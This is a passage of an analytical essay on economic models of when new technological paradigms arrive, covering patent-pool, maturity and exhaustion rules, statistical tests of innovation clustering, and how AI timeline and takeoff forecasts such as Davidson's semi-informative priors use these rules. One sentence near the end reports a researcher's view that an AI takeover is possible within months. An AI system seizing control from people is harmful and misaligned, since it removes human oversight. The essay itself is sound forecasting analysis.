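A paradigm therefore can't just be an unusually large draw from the pool that produces ordinary patents. To use the record rule for paradigms, a modeller has to assume a separate pool of projects that each try a new basic approach, and count only those projects in K. Nobody has a good count of them, and K could be much smaller than the total amount of research in the field.

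Kortum's model also fits some of the data poorly. With moderate discounting of future profits, it predicts that a larger share of people work in research than actually do. He can match the actual share with parameters from the econometric studies, but then industrial research explains only 10 to 20% of productivity growth.

The most questionable assumption is that the pool stays the same. A short teaching text, *Innovation as a search process*, points out that researchers learn from each advance and stop considering techniques that are plainly worse than the current one. If the worst idea they would consider improves in step with the best technique in use, the chance that a new idea is an improvement stays constant, and the arrival rate is again proportional to S. Van Bochove (2012), in *Basic Research and Prosperity*, takes an intermediate position, in which draws come from a Pareto distribution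 and basic research improves the odds of later draws.

The two versions give similar results in the first months after a thirtyfold jump in research effort, since the arrival rate h is thirty times higher in both, but they differ a great deal later. If each new paradigm opens a fresh pool of possibilities, h stays thirty times higher for as long as the additional researchers keep working. If all paradigms come from the same pool, most of the additional breakthroughs come early, and after that even a very large research workforce has to keep growing to maintain the old rate.

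## Paradigms that depend on the state of the old one

In some economic models, a technology becomes more likely to produce a successor as it becomes more useful, while in others the successor arrives when the old technology can yield few further gains.

### Mature technologies as building blocks

Schaefer and colleagues argue that each general purpose technology grows out of the applied knowledge that people built up under earlier ones. Their examples include the printing press and the computer. Johannes Gutenberg adapted movable type from the stamps that jewellers used to mark their products, and modelled the press on the wine press. Paper, which suited printing better than handwriting, was already available. The computer needed electricity, and its inventors could draw on the punched cards of the Jacquard loom.

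Their arrival rule is

h = φB

where φ (phi) is a constant and B is the level of the current technology, meaning how much it helps firms to improve their products. Firms know little about a new technology, so B starts low. As they make improvements with it they accumulate applied knowledge, and B rises, slowly at first and then faster.

The arrival rate therefore falls when a new technology replaces a mature one, and then climbs again. Schaefer and colleagues set φ at 0.0045 per year, so the mean wait is 1/0.0045, or about 222 years, at B = 1 and about ten years at B = 22. If the successor starts at B = 5, h drops from 0.099 to 0.0225 and the mean wait rises to 44 years. These figures assume B stays constant. It normally rises, so actual waits are shorter. In their typical simulation, the drops appear only later. Early on, so much knowledge accumulates under the first technology that the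 second starts at a higher level than the first reached.

Schaefer and colleagues chose their parameters so that the average of 1,000 simulations came close to the eleven arrivals in Carlaw and Lipsey's list of historical technologies for 1809 to 2008. The match is therefore not evidence for the rule. Individual simulations produced between 4 and 24 arrivals. Chance alone can explain that spread, since a fixed rate of 0.055 per year, which also gives eleven arrivals on average, would produce between about 2 and 23 in a thousand simulations.

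In Schaefer and colleagues' equation, Bmax limits how much B can rise in a single year, although they call it the upper limit of a technology and set it at 6. Their plot of B in a typical simulation has a scale that goes up to 100. If B could not exceed 6, h could not exceed 0.027, and 200 years would bring at most 5.4 arrivals on average. At B = 100, the mean wait would be just over two years. Because B has no cap, a successor keeps becoming more likely for as long as a technology matures.

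Research effort affects arrival only by raising B. Suppose B is 10 and rising by 1 a year when a thirtyfold increase in research makes it rise by 30 a year instead. On the first day h is still 0.045, after a year it is 0.18, and after two years it is 0.315. The chance of a breakthrough in the first year is 11%, compared with 74% if h had risen thirtyfold at once. The median wait is 2.9 years, compared with six months under proportional arrival and ten years without the additional research.

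This example assumes that B rises in proportion to research. The paper's equations instead divide the stock of applied knowledge by current research spending, partly to stop the starting level of new technologies from growing to infinity. Read literally, they imply that a sudden jump in spending would at first slow the rise of B, because the same knowledge would be divided by a larger number. This is probably a side effect of the scaling and not meant as a claim about research, since the model was not designed for sudden jumps and spending in it normally grows along with knowledge.

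### Running out of combinations

Researchers may also start to look for something else when a mature technology has little left to improve. The economist Ola Olsson models this with a kind of map on which every idea is a point and similar ideas lie close together. Researchers combine two old ideas to make a new one, which lies on the straight line between them.

Suppose people know three ideas, represented as the corners of a triangle. By combining them, and then combining the results, they can gradually fill the triangle but never reach a point outside it. Once the triangle is full, combining ideas produces nothing new. *Entrepreneurship as Recombinant Growth* adds that combining ideas costs more the further apart they are, and that combining close ones is the most profitable, so firms have good reason to proceed in small steps.

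Researchers need a discovery to get outside the triangle, meaning an idea beyond its edges that nobody derived from the existing ones. A discovery has no use until a radical innovation connects it to existing knowledge, which opens up new space for combinations. If one side of the triangle is 10 units long and the discovery lies 4 units beyond it, the connection adds a new triangle with an area of 20. A discovery only 1 unit away would add just 5, but would take fewer resources to connect.

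The cycle in Olsson's (2001) model is much like the one in de Vaal and colleagues' model. Firms attempt costly and risky radical innovations only when small improvements have nearly used up the existing space, and profits and income growth have fallen towards zero. Radical innovation should therefore be most intense when growth is poor, and Olsson finds some empirical support for this.

The economist Gerhard Mensch argued in the 1970s that major innovations cluster in depressions, when firms have run out of profitable ways to expand in their existing markets. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, reports that other economists sharply criticised Mensch's data. Ayres thinks some clustering did occur, but says it could be accidental or have political or military causes.

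Discoveries stay exogenous in Olsson's 2001 model. Firms decide when to look for a way to use them but do not affect how often they occur.

This limits how much additional research can achieve. Suppose that 1,000 researchers take twenty years to fill the space within a paradigm, that discoveries turn up at a fixed rate of 0.1 per year, and that the same researchers need another ten years on average to turn a discovery into a new paradigm. There is an 86% chance that at least one discovery has turned up by the time the space is full, and each paradigm lasts about 31 years on average. With 30,000 researchers, the space is full after eight months, and the chance of a discovery by then is only 6%. The researchers usually have to wait about another ten years for one, then need about four months to turn it into a new paradigm. Each paradigm then lasts about ten years on average, so thirty times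 as much research makes new paradigms arrive only about three times as fast.

In Olsson's *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005), a larger pool of researchers leads to more frequent paradigm shifts in the long run, so each paradigm is shorter. The short-run effect on growth is ambiguous, presumably because more researchers make improvements faster but also run out of them sooner. Discoveries in this version are unintentional but not necessarily exogenous. If researchers stumble on them while working on something else, as Fleming did, having more researchers would also shorten the ten-year wait in the example.

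### Using up and renewing opportunity

In Olsson's model, either all researchers work on small improvements or all work on radical innovations. Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, trace this to the assumption that adding researchers to one kind of work never lowers what each of them achieves. Everyone then goes wherever the return is higher, as when all 1,000 researchers in the earlier example switched after twenty years. Growiec and Schumacher assume diminishing returns instead, so both kinds of work go on at the same time.

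Researchers then shift gradually. Suppose that doubling the number of people on either kind of work multiplies its output by only 1.41. If radical research is worth a third as much as the same amount of work on improvements, 10% of researchers will do it. Once the old paradigm has declined so far that radical research is worth three times as much, 90% will. The number of people doing radical research rises ninefold, but their output only triples because of the diminishing returns.

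Growiec and Schumacher describe the process with two equations. With the letters changed to match the Jones equation, A is the level of technology, X is the remaining opportunity, S₁ is research on improvements and S₂ is research on radical innovations:

dA/dt = c₁ S₁^λ X^μ

dX/dt = c₂ S₂^λ A^ν − c₁ S₁^λ X^μ

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how productive researchers are, and the exponents μ (mu) and ν (nu) are both between 0 and 1. Every improvement adds to A exactly what it removes from X. Radical innovations add to X but don't directly change A. The term A^ν replaces Olsson's chance discoveries, on the reasoning that people who know more can use more discoveries.

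*Technological Opportunity, Long-Run Growth, and Convergence* (Growiec and Schumacher, 2007), an earlier version, uses the camera as one of its examples. In its account, Joseph Niépce's first camera of 1814 needed eight hours to take a picture, so it did not raise productivity. But it opened up a long series of improvements, which cut the exposure time to two or three seconds by 1851 and produced roll film in 1888.

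If X were always equal to A, the first equation would be the Jones equation, with μ equal to 1 − β. The Jones equation therefore assumes that opportunity grows at the same rate as technology. Growiec and Schumacher warn that estimates based on it could be systematically wrong if opportunity has grown at a different rate.

In the long run, the rate at which radical research opens up new opportunities can determine the pace of progress. In a simplified case, radical research opens up 5 units of opportunity a year, and improvements use up a tenth of the remaining stock each year. The stock settles at 50 units, and technology advances by 5 units a year. Now suppose work on improvements becomes thirty times as fast, while radical research stays the same. Researchers use up most of the 50 units within a year, and technology then goes back to advancing by 5 units a year.

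Growiec and Schumacher also conclude that growth eventually stops if μ is larger than ν, because improvements then use up opportunity faster than radical innovations renew it. Their equations do not seem to imply this. As X approaches zero, improvements slow to almost nothing, but radical research still adds to X at the same rate. Opportunity therefore can't run out as long as some radical research succeeds. Growth would depend on the rate of renewal, but would continue as long as the number of researchers kept growing.

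Firms may not do the right amount of radical research. In the market version of the model, people who open up opportunities earn licence fees from those who use them, and these fees determine how many researchers do radical work. No firm takes into account that its improvements leave less opportunity for others. In Growiec and Schumacher's calibration, the market outcome differs substantially from the best possible one.

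In the model, radical innovations add to opportunity in a continuous flow, so new paradigms have no arrival dates. The flow can rise and fall in cycles as researchers move between the two kinds of work, even without any randomness in the model. The model suits an economy with many small paradigms at different stages better than a single field in which one large breakthrough has yet to arrive.

### Barriers and breakthroughs

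Ayres uses engineering and the laws of nature to explain why paradigms run out. In his account, a breakthrough opens up a new area, researchers explore it until little is left to discover, and progress then stops at a barrier until someone gets past it.

Steel-making is one of his main examples. Smelting iron ore requires a furnace at about 1,100°C, which people had achieved since the late Middle Ages. Turning the resulting brittle iron into steel by the ton requires more than 1,540°C. Raising a furnace from 1,500 to 1,550°C was therefore worth far more than raising it from 1,300 to 1,350°C, which made nothing new possible. In the 1850s Henry Bessemer reached the required temperature by blowing air through the molten iron, which burned the carbon in it and heated it further. Cheap steel then made skyscrapers, barbed wire and tin cans possible.

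Ayres gives figures for how returns decline between breakthroughs. Burton's original process for making petrol from heavier oils, introduced in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. The major new processes that followed cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each improved performance by 22% to 35%. According to figures from the consultant Richard Foster, the first $60 million of research on rayon tyre cord raised performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25%, and the last $25 million by 5%.

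By that time nylon was already better than rayon. The figures are therefore good evidence that a paradigm can run out, but not that running out leads to a successor, since nylon existed before rayon reached its limits.

Ayres thinks the chance of a major innovation depends critically on the state of the supporting technology. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that navigators needed a clock that would keep time on a moving ship, but such a clock needed good spring steel, which was hard to make until the 1740s. Richard Trevithick's locomotive was too heavy for the wooden and cast iron rails of his day. Practical railways needed stronger rails of rolled iron, which came in 1821.

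Schaefer and colleagues also make a new paradigm's arrival depend on existing technology, but in their model every improvement under the current paradigm helps a little. In Ayres's examples, most improvements make no difference to the next breakthrough, but one, often in another field, makes it possible. A sudden increase in research on clocks in 1700 would have done little for navigation unless some of that research had gone into steel.

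Ayres also argues that strong demand cannot make up for a lack of opportunity, and that demand without opportunity usually leads to cosmetic change or none at all. After the hydrogen bomb, most scientists assumed that a fusion reactor would not be much harder to build than a fission reactor. Then they found that the hot gas in the reactor was unstable in previously unknown ways, and by 1987 the expected date of a practical power plant was moving further away every year.

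The search for the transistor went very differently. Around 1940, a few senior executives in the Bell telephone system realised that their electromechanical switches would use huge amounts of electricity by the 1960s, so Bell Laboratories looked for a switch that used less. Semiconductors turned out to make one possible. A team of three did most of the work, and transistors were working in circuits by 1948. The fusion researchers had at least as strong a reason to search, and they received far more money over the following decades.

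### Searching and finding

The exhaustion of a paradigm gives people a reason to look for another one, but it does not by itself make them more likely to find it. A small change to the proportional arrival rule keeps the two effects apart:

h = a w S

Here S is the total number of researchers, w is the share of them who are searching for a new paradigm, and a is each searcher's chance of success per year. Exhaustion raises w, which cannot exceed 1. If a tenth of researchers are already searching, exhaustion can therefore raise h at most tenfold. Discoveries and better supporting technology raise a instead.

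*Is the Long Wave Getting Shorter* (Dowling, 2003) makes a similar separation. Each general purpose technology in the model allows a limited number of profitable products, and most firms return to searching for a new technology only when few products are left to develop. The number left does not affect the search itself, and firms treat the probability that a search succeeds as constant when they compare the profits from searching and from developing products.

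In the earlier example, the 1,000 researchers switched to searching after twenty years, when improving the old paradigm paid each of them less than searching did. Each searcher had a one in 10,000 chance per year of finding a paradigm worth $500 million, an average return of $50,000 a year. Suppose instead that the chance is one in a million and the new paradigm is worth $50 billion. The average return is still $50,000 a year, so everyone switches at the same time. But h falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the mean wait rises from ten years to 1,000. Someone who saw only that the old paradigm was exhausted and that everyone had started searching could not tell the two cases apart.

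In the extreme case there is no successor to find, so a is zero. Firms that know this will not pay for a search. If they do not know it, w may rise to 1, but h stays at zero however many researchers they hire. Growiec and Schumacher's equations give the same result. With c₂ at zero, every unit added to A comes out of X, so their total never changes. If A is 100 and X is 50, A cannot rise above 150. If the researchers would have reached that ceiling in 55 years, thirty times as many would reach it in ten years with λ at 0.5, and A would then stop growing.

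Under Schaefer and colleagues' rule, h depends only on how mature the old technology is, so the result is very different. At B = 22, the chance of a breakthrough within fifty years is 99%, whether or not there is anything to find. A modeller who simply makes h rise as A approaches its ceiling will get the same kind of result. Such a rule makes sense only if whatever brings a paradigm close to its ceiling also helps to produce the next one, for example by supplying the parts.

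In practice, nobody can be sure that a successor does not exist, but exhausted paradigms can last a long time. Ayres lists steel-making, glass-making, steam engines, internal combustion engines and hydraulic turbines as technologies whose last major breakthroughs had come many decades before 1987. He thought most of them needed stronger materials to advance further, which more research on turbines or engines would not necessarily provide.

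Researchers can also think that a paradigm is exhausted when it is not. Ayres noted in 1987 that progress in computer chess had slowed and that the best programs were still much weaker than the best human players. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using much faster hardware and largely the same approach of searching through possible moves. If the slowdown had convinced everyone working on computer chess that they needed a new paradigm, they would have given up the old one too early.

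## What the historical record can show about arrival rates

Some historical examples support each arrival rule, so one test is to count breakthroughs over a long period. If the rate is fixed, equal periods should contain roughly equal numbers of breakthroughs. If research effort or accumulated knowledge raises the rate, the number per period should grow. If exhaustion prompts new paradigms, breakthroughs might cluster when many old technologies run out of improvements at the same time.

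### Twenty-four technologies in ten thousand years

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, in *Economic Transformations*, a book of 2005, attribute the West's long-term growth to a series of technological revolutions. Their list of general purpose technologies has 24 entries, with these approximate dates:

| Period | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 9000–1200 BC | domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 |
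| Early Middle Ages | waterwheel | 1 |
| 15th century | three-masted sailing ship | 1 |
| 16th century | printing | 1 |
| 17th century | none | 0 |
| 18th century | steam engine, factory system | 2 |
| 19th century | railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 4 |
| 20th century | motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
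| 21st century | nanotechnology | 1 |

A constant rate could easily produce four arrivals in one century and seven in the next, although Schaefer and colleagues write that the acceleration seems undeniable. If h was the same in both centuries, each of the eleven arrivals was equally likely to fall in either, like eleven tosses of a fair coin. Eleven tosses give seven or more heads 27% of the time, and at least seven of either heads or tails 55% of the time. Adding the eighteenth century doesn't change much. More than a quarter of the time, a constant rate would produce three counts at least as uneven as two, four and seven.

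These counts don't show that the rate stayed the same, either. The 95% confidence interval for the twentieth-century rate runs from less than half the nineteenth-century rate to about eight times it.

Over longer periods, a fixed rate does fail to fit the record. The seven ancient technologies took about 7,800 years to arrive. At that rate, the chance of seven arriving in a single century is about one in a hundred billion. A fixed rate fits even the last six centuries poorly. Two technologies arrived in the first three centuries and thirteen in the last three, and a constant rate would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

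Unless the list is badly wrong, something raised the arrival rate between the Bronze Age and the twentieth century. The rise was uneven, although Schaefer and colleagues describe it as steady. The first three technologies arrived within about 2,000 years of each other, but the wheel came at least 3,000 years later. The waterwheel came more than 1,500 years after iron.

### What counts as a breakthrough

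The counts for recent centuries depend heavily on how a few technologies are dated and classified. The list dates the steam engine and the factory system to the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century. If both belong to the nineteenth, the counts for the eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth centuries are zero, six and seven. Someone could also treat the motor vehicle as an application of the internal combustion engine, lean production as a refinement of mass production, and the internet as a use of computers. The twentieth century would then have four arrivals, the same as the nineteenth if the steam engine and the factory system are counted in the eighteenth.

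Schaefer and colleagues concede that nobody can settle conclusively which technologies qualify, and Bekar and colleagues accept that marginal cases may remain uncertain.

Compilers of such lists also tend to divide recent history more finely. The domestication of plants is a single entry, although people domesticated wheat, rice and maize separately in different parts of the world. Mass production and lean production are separate entries from the same century. The list dates nanotechnology to "sometime in the 21st century", so that entry is partly a forecast.

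There is also a bias in the other direction. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, points out that people often recognise a major innovation only years later, so any list is likely to include too few recent ones. His data showed fewer innovations in the 1960s, but for this reason he treated the decline as a very preliminary finding.

The historical record leaves out failures altogether. Edgerton (2008), in *Invention*, complains that historians have covered only some of the technologies that later succeeded. The record therefore doesn't show how many attempts were made. Seven breakthroughs from twenty serious attempts would look the same in it as seven from 2,000, but would imply a very different chance of success for the next attempt.

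### Mensch and the depression trigger

Economists who study long waves, the supposed cycles of about fifty years in economic growth, have compiled longer lists. These lists cover basic innovations, the first commercial uses of fundamentally new products or processes. Most are smaller than general purpose technologies, but each of the main lists has well over a hundred, which makes statistical tests more useful.

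Mensch claimed that major innovations cluster in depressions, based on a list he published in 1975 that seemed to show narrow clusters in the 1880s and 1930s. He thought firms neglected existing inventions as long as their current products earned good profits. *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935*, a 1980 paper, applies a similar idea to the Great Depression. It attributes stagnation to too many innovations that made existing production more efficient and too few that expanded the economy, and argues that the crisis left the economy ready for a burst of basic innovations.

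If Mensch was right, exhaustion affected when breakthroughs were adopted more than when they were discovered. In his data, inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations, so depressions seemed to bring existing inventions into use. Having more inventors would not necessarily have brought them into use sooner.

The economists John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete replied in 1981 that Mensch's source was never meant to be a representative sample and covered inventions more than innovations. They found much weaker clustering, mostly at the beginning of economic upswings. Solomos Solomou argued in 1986 that the dates were consistent with chance.

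Kleinknecht accepted much of the criticism of Mensch's narrow clusters, but defended broader waves that preceded the waves in economic growth by 10 to 15 years. One list he used, from Haustein and Neuwirth's *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (1982), has an average of 0.86 basic innovations per year in 1861–1881, 1.76 in 1881–1901, 0.81 in 1901–1927 and 1.44 in 1927–1962. Kleinknecht found each of these changes statistically significant. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, he saw only a steady increase.

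His main test combined three lists and counted an innovation three times if it appeared on all of them. He wanted to give more weight to innovations the compilers agreed on, but repeated counting also exaggerates bunching. If every innovation counted three times, the mean would triple but the variance would rise ninefold, so purely random arrivals would look heavily clustered.

Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, also objects that Kleinknecht's test assumes normally distributed data, which small yearly counts are not, and does not account for the upward trend. Silverberg adds that choosing the periods to match supposed long waves may pick out stretches that were above or below average by chance.

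### Breaking the waves

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) used a method designed for counts. They merged Haustein and Neuwirth's list with one by the economist Jaap van Duijn, counted each innovation once and took the earlier date when the lists disagreed. The resulting series runs from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight innovations a year.

They fitted Poisson regressions, in which the expected number of innovations follows a smooth curve through time and the actual number varies randomly around it. In a Poisson process the variance equals the mean, so a field that averages two innovations a year should also have a variance of two. A higher variance suggests clustering. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert had already found that the arrival rate rose by 0.5% to 1% a year, and that some excess variance remained after they removed this trend.

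Silverberg and Verspagen therefore also fitted negative binomial models, in which the expected number itself varies at random. If the expected number is one in half the years and three in the other half, in no particular order, the average count is still two, but the variance is three. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better than pure Poisson models with the same or a more complicated trend.

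The clustering therefore seems to be real, but Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between clusters and no sign that one cluster helped cause another. This is some evidence against the idea that depressions trigger innovations, because a depression lasts for years and should raise the rate of innovation throughout. Silverberg and Lehnert's results are also evidence against it, because in their model innovations predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, but economic conditions did not predict innovations.

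De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different conclusion from the same series. They estimate that the expected number of innovations grew by about 1% a year, from 0.3 in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976. They also report cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, although the 13-year and 34-year cycles are not statistically significant.

The other three cycles are less convincing than their significance levels make them look. De Groot and Franses tried every length from 1 to 66 years and kept those that fitted best, which makes a good fit by chance much more likely. They also used a pure Poisson model, so random clusters of the kind Silverberg and Verspagen found could look like part of a cycle. The data cover only three and a half repetitions of the 61-year cycle. Even if the cycles are real, they support Mensch for only part of the period. Innovations peaked near the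 low points of the long wave after 1883, but before 1850 they were scarcest at those points.

None of this rules out that exhaustion matters within a single field. Suppose an economy has 100 fields, and each replaces its paradigm after 30 to 70 years, when the old one is exhausted. If the fields start at different times, about two new paradigms arrive each year, and the yearly totals look almost exactly like a Poisson process, with no bunching, even though exhaustion determined every arrival. The tests are therefore evidence against a trigger that affects the whole economy at once, but they provide little evidence about whether a stalled field is more likely to find its next paradigm.

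### Several rules, one trend

The upward trend is hard to attribute to research effort, because effort grew over the same two centuries as accumulated knowledge and much else.

Suppose that research effort grew by 4% a year while the arrival rate grew by 1%. (Kortum's sixfold rise in American research employment over about four decades is a little faster than that.) The simplest reading is that the effort elasticity θ is 0.25. But breakthroughs may also have become harder to find as people used up the easier ones. A rule that includes both effects is

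h = c S^θ / K^m

where S is research effort, K is all research so far, c is a constant, and m measures how much past research adds to the difficulty. After long growth at a steady rate g, S and K both grow at that rate, so h grows at the rate (θ − m)g. The trend therefore gives only the difference between θ and m, which here is 0.25. It fits θ = 0.25 with m = 0 exactly as well as θ = 1 with m = 0.75.

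In a third version, θ and m are both zero, and something other than research effort, such as better education or wider trade, raised the rate by 1% a year. All three versions produce the same historical curve. But if research jumped thirtyfold, h would immediately rise to 2.3 times its old level in the first version and thirty times in the second, and would not change in the third.

Even a constant arrival rate in the historical record would not show whether the rate is fixed or depends on research. When θ and m both equal 1, the formula becomes the record rule, h = S/K up to a constant, which looks like a fixed rate as long as research grows steadily.

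The record counts against the simplest form of proportional arrival, in which the search never gets harder. If fifty times as many people did research in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth, and the nineteenth produced four general purpose technologies, the twentieth should have produced 200. It would be hard to list that many, even by dividing recent history very finely. Research effort could still strongly affect the arrival rate if new technologies also became harder to find.

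Research effort is also hard to measure. Professional laboratories are the easiest part to count, but Langlois (2019) argues that important innovations before and during the Depression also came from many other sources. Suppose a country starts with 1,000 laboratory researchers and 9,000 independent inventors, and later has 19,000 laboratory researchers and 1,000 independent inventors. Total effort has doubled, but the number of laboratory researchers has grown nineteenfold. If breakthroughs also doubled, the true θ is 1, but an economist who used only the laboratory figures would estimate 0.24.

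### What would separate the rules

Kleinknecht notes that gradual changes, such as the rise of the professional research laboratory, can explain a trend but not waves. For a similar reason, the best evidence about θ would come from periods when research effort departed sharply from its trend.

Suppose a field has an arrival rate of 0.1 per year, and its research effort then triples and stays at that level for five years. If θ is zero, the chance of a breakthrough in that time is 39%. If θ is 1, and five years of extra work do not use up much of what there is to find, the chance is 78%. A single field would prove little, because a breakthrough is only twice as likely when θ is 1. With twenty such fields, about eight should have a breakthrough if θ is zero and about sixteen if it is 1, so we could usually tell the two cases apart.

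The reason research effort changed also matters. Governments and companies like to fund fields that already look promising, so a breakthrough that follows a rise in funding may show only that the funders expected it. A war or a budget crisis gives better evidence of how effort affects arrival rates, provided that it changes the amount of research for reasons unrelated to the state of the science.

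The other useful comparison is between fields whose research effort grew at different rates. Take three fields of equal difficulty, each with a long history of steady growth. Their arrival rates, relative to field A, would be:

| Field | Researchers | Growth per year | Fixed rate | Proportional to effort | Record rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
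| C | 10,000 | 2% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Field C has ten times as many researchers as A, but this affects the predicted arrival rate only under proportional arrival, and B's faster growth affects it only under the record rule. Real fields also differ in difficulty, and promising ones attract researchers, so a fair test would have to follow each field over time as well. It would also need a count of paradigms that applies the same standard to every field, which existing lists of innovations do not provide. Johan Chu and James Evans compared scientific fields of different sizes, but they measured how often the most cited papers change, which is at best an indirect measure of how often new paradigms arrive.

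## How AI forecasts and takeoff models treat new paradigms

AI forecasters also have to choose an arrival rule, although few of them describe it that way. The clearest example is Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimated the chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. AGI is a level of ability and might not require a new paradigm, but the report treats it as a single breakthrough that could arrive at any time, so the same arithmetic applies to both.

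### One breakthrough, three kinds of trial

Davidson deliberately left out how AI works and how close it might be to AGI. He asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who has been in isolation since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. This person has heard only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI.

The method treats the history of the field as a series of failed trials. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic answer to such problems, puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. With one trial a year, the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson therefore starts from a much lower first-trial probability, 1/X. After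 n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(X + n/v)

where v sets how firmly the forecaster holds to the starting guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) has an example with X = 100. A hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly uses v = 1, and then the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

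m/(X + n + m − 1)

The central value of X is 300, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,000. Davidson chose it by considering how long other ambitious technologies took once a serious field was trying to build them, and how rarely a technology transforms work and society. With 65 failed years from 1956 to 2020 and 16 more to come, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/380, or 4%. (Epoch AI gives 4% as the first-trial probability, which seems to be a confusion with this result.)

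With calendar years as trials, arrival is exogenous, and barren years change only the forecaster's estimate of the rate. Davidson also tried two other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years that people have spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% rise in the computing power, or compute, used to develop the largest AI system. The chances of AGI by 2036 are then:

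| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the central column, the two other definitions raise the chance twofold and almost fourfold because both inputs were growing unusually fast. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036, compared with a long-run average of 4% for American research and development. If total researcher-years grow at the same rate as the workforce, a year contains about ten trials at 11% but only four at 4%. The chance therefore depends on the growth rate of cumulative effort, K, as it does under the record rule.

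The choice of trial definition would matter far more after research is automated. Calendar-year trials would come no faster, while researcher-year trials would come faster as AI systems added researcher-years. Trials defined by increases in compute would stop if compute stayed fixed, so taken literally, that definition gives no chance of a breakthrough from software research alone.

Davidson gave each definition a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is unachievable the remaining 10%, then updated these weights on the failure to build AGI so far. For example, if one definition implied a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another implied 25%, equal weights on the two would become two thirds and one third. The overall estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

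Many forecasters now expect much faster progress than that. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

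Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover by AI systems is possible within six to twelve months. They were reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

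These forecasts rely on what AI systems can already do, which is the evidence Davidson left out. They don't show which definition of a trial was right. If AGI comes soon, it would somewhat favour the definitions with higher estimates, but a single breakthrough cannot show how breakthroughs depend on research.

### From separate arrivals to a smooth curve

Most models of takeoff speed use the Jones equation or something like it, so efficiency, A, rises along a smooth curve and new paradigms don't arrive as separate events. But separate arrivals also look like a smooth curve when they are small and frequent enough.

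If improvements arrive at a rate of h per year and each multiplies A by a factor q, average growth is the arrival rate times the size of the step, as in Aghion and Howitt's model:

g = h ln q

If efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or 1.10. A field could achieve this with 110 improvements of 1% each a year, or with a tenfold breakthrough about every 25 months on average. Average growth is the same in both cases. With the small improvements, chance makes a typical year's growth differ from the average by only about a tenth. With the breakthroughs, 62% of years bring no progress.

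Now let the arrival rate depend on research labour, L, and on how far the technology has already come:

h = c L^λ A^(−β)

where c is a constant. Multiplying by ln q gives the growth rate, and multiplying again by A gives

dA/dt = (c ln q) L^λ A^(1−β)

This is the Jones equation, with δ equal to c ln q. The exponent λ is the effort elasticity of the individual improvements, and β measures how much rarer they become as A rises. The Jones equation therefore describes average progress when the arrival of improvements depends on effort. This averaging works well if each step is small enough to leave h almost unchanged, but badly for a tenfold breakthrough, which might come next month or in ten years.

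Real progress presumably includes both small improvements and new paradigms. Suppose small improvements contribute 0.64 to the annual growth rate of efficiency, and a new paradigm that multiplies efficiency by ten arrives every five years on average. The paradigms contribute 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, so growth averages 1.10 and efficiency again triples each year. If research effort has also tripled each year, an economist who divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort will estimate the returns parameter, r, to be 1.

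A takeoff model that uses this estimate assumes that more research speeds up new paradigms as much as it speeds up small improvements. If paradigms instead arrive every five years regardless of research effort, only the small improvements respond to effort, and their r is 0.64/1.10, or 0.58. A model with an r of 1 predicts steady growth after automation, but with an r of 0.58, growth from small improvements would fade, apart from an occasional boost when a new paradigm arrives.

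If no new paradigm arrived in the years the data cover, on the other hand, an estimate of r leaves out paradigms entirely and would be too low if automated research produced some. In either case, the estimate depends on whether one or two paradigms happened to arrive in those years, however many small improvements the data include.

### Takeoff within the current paradigm

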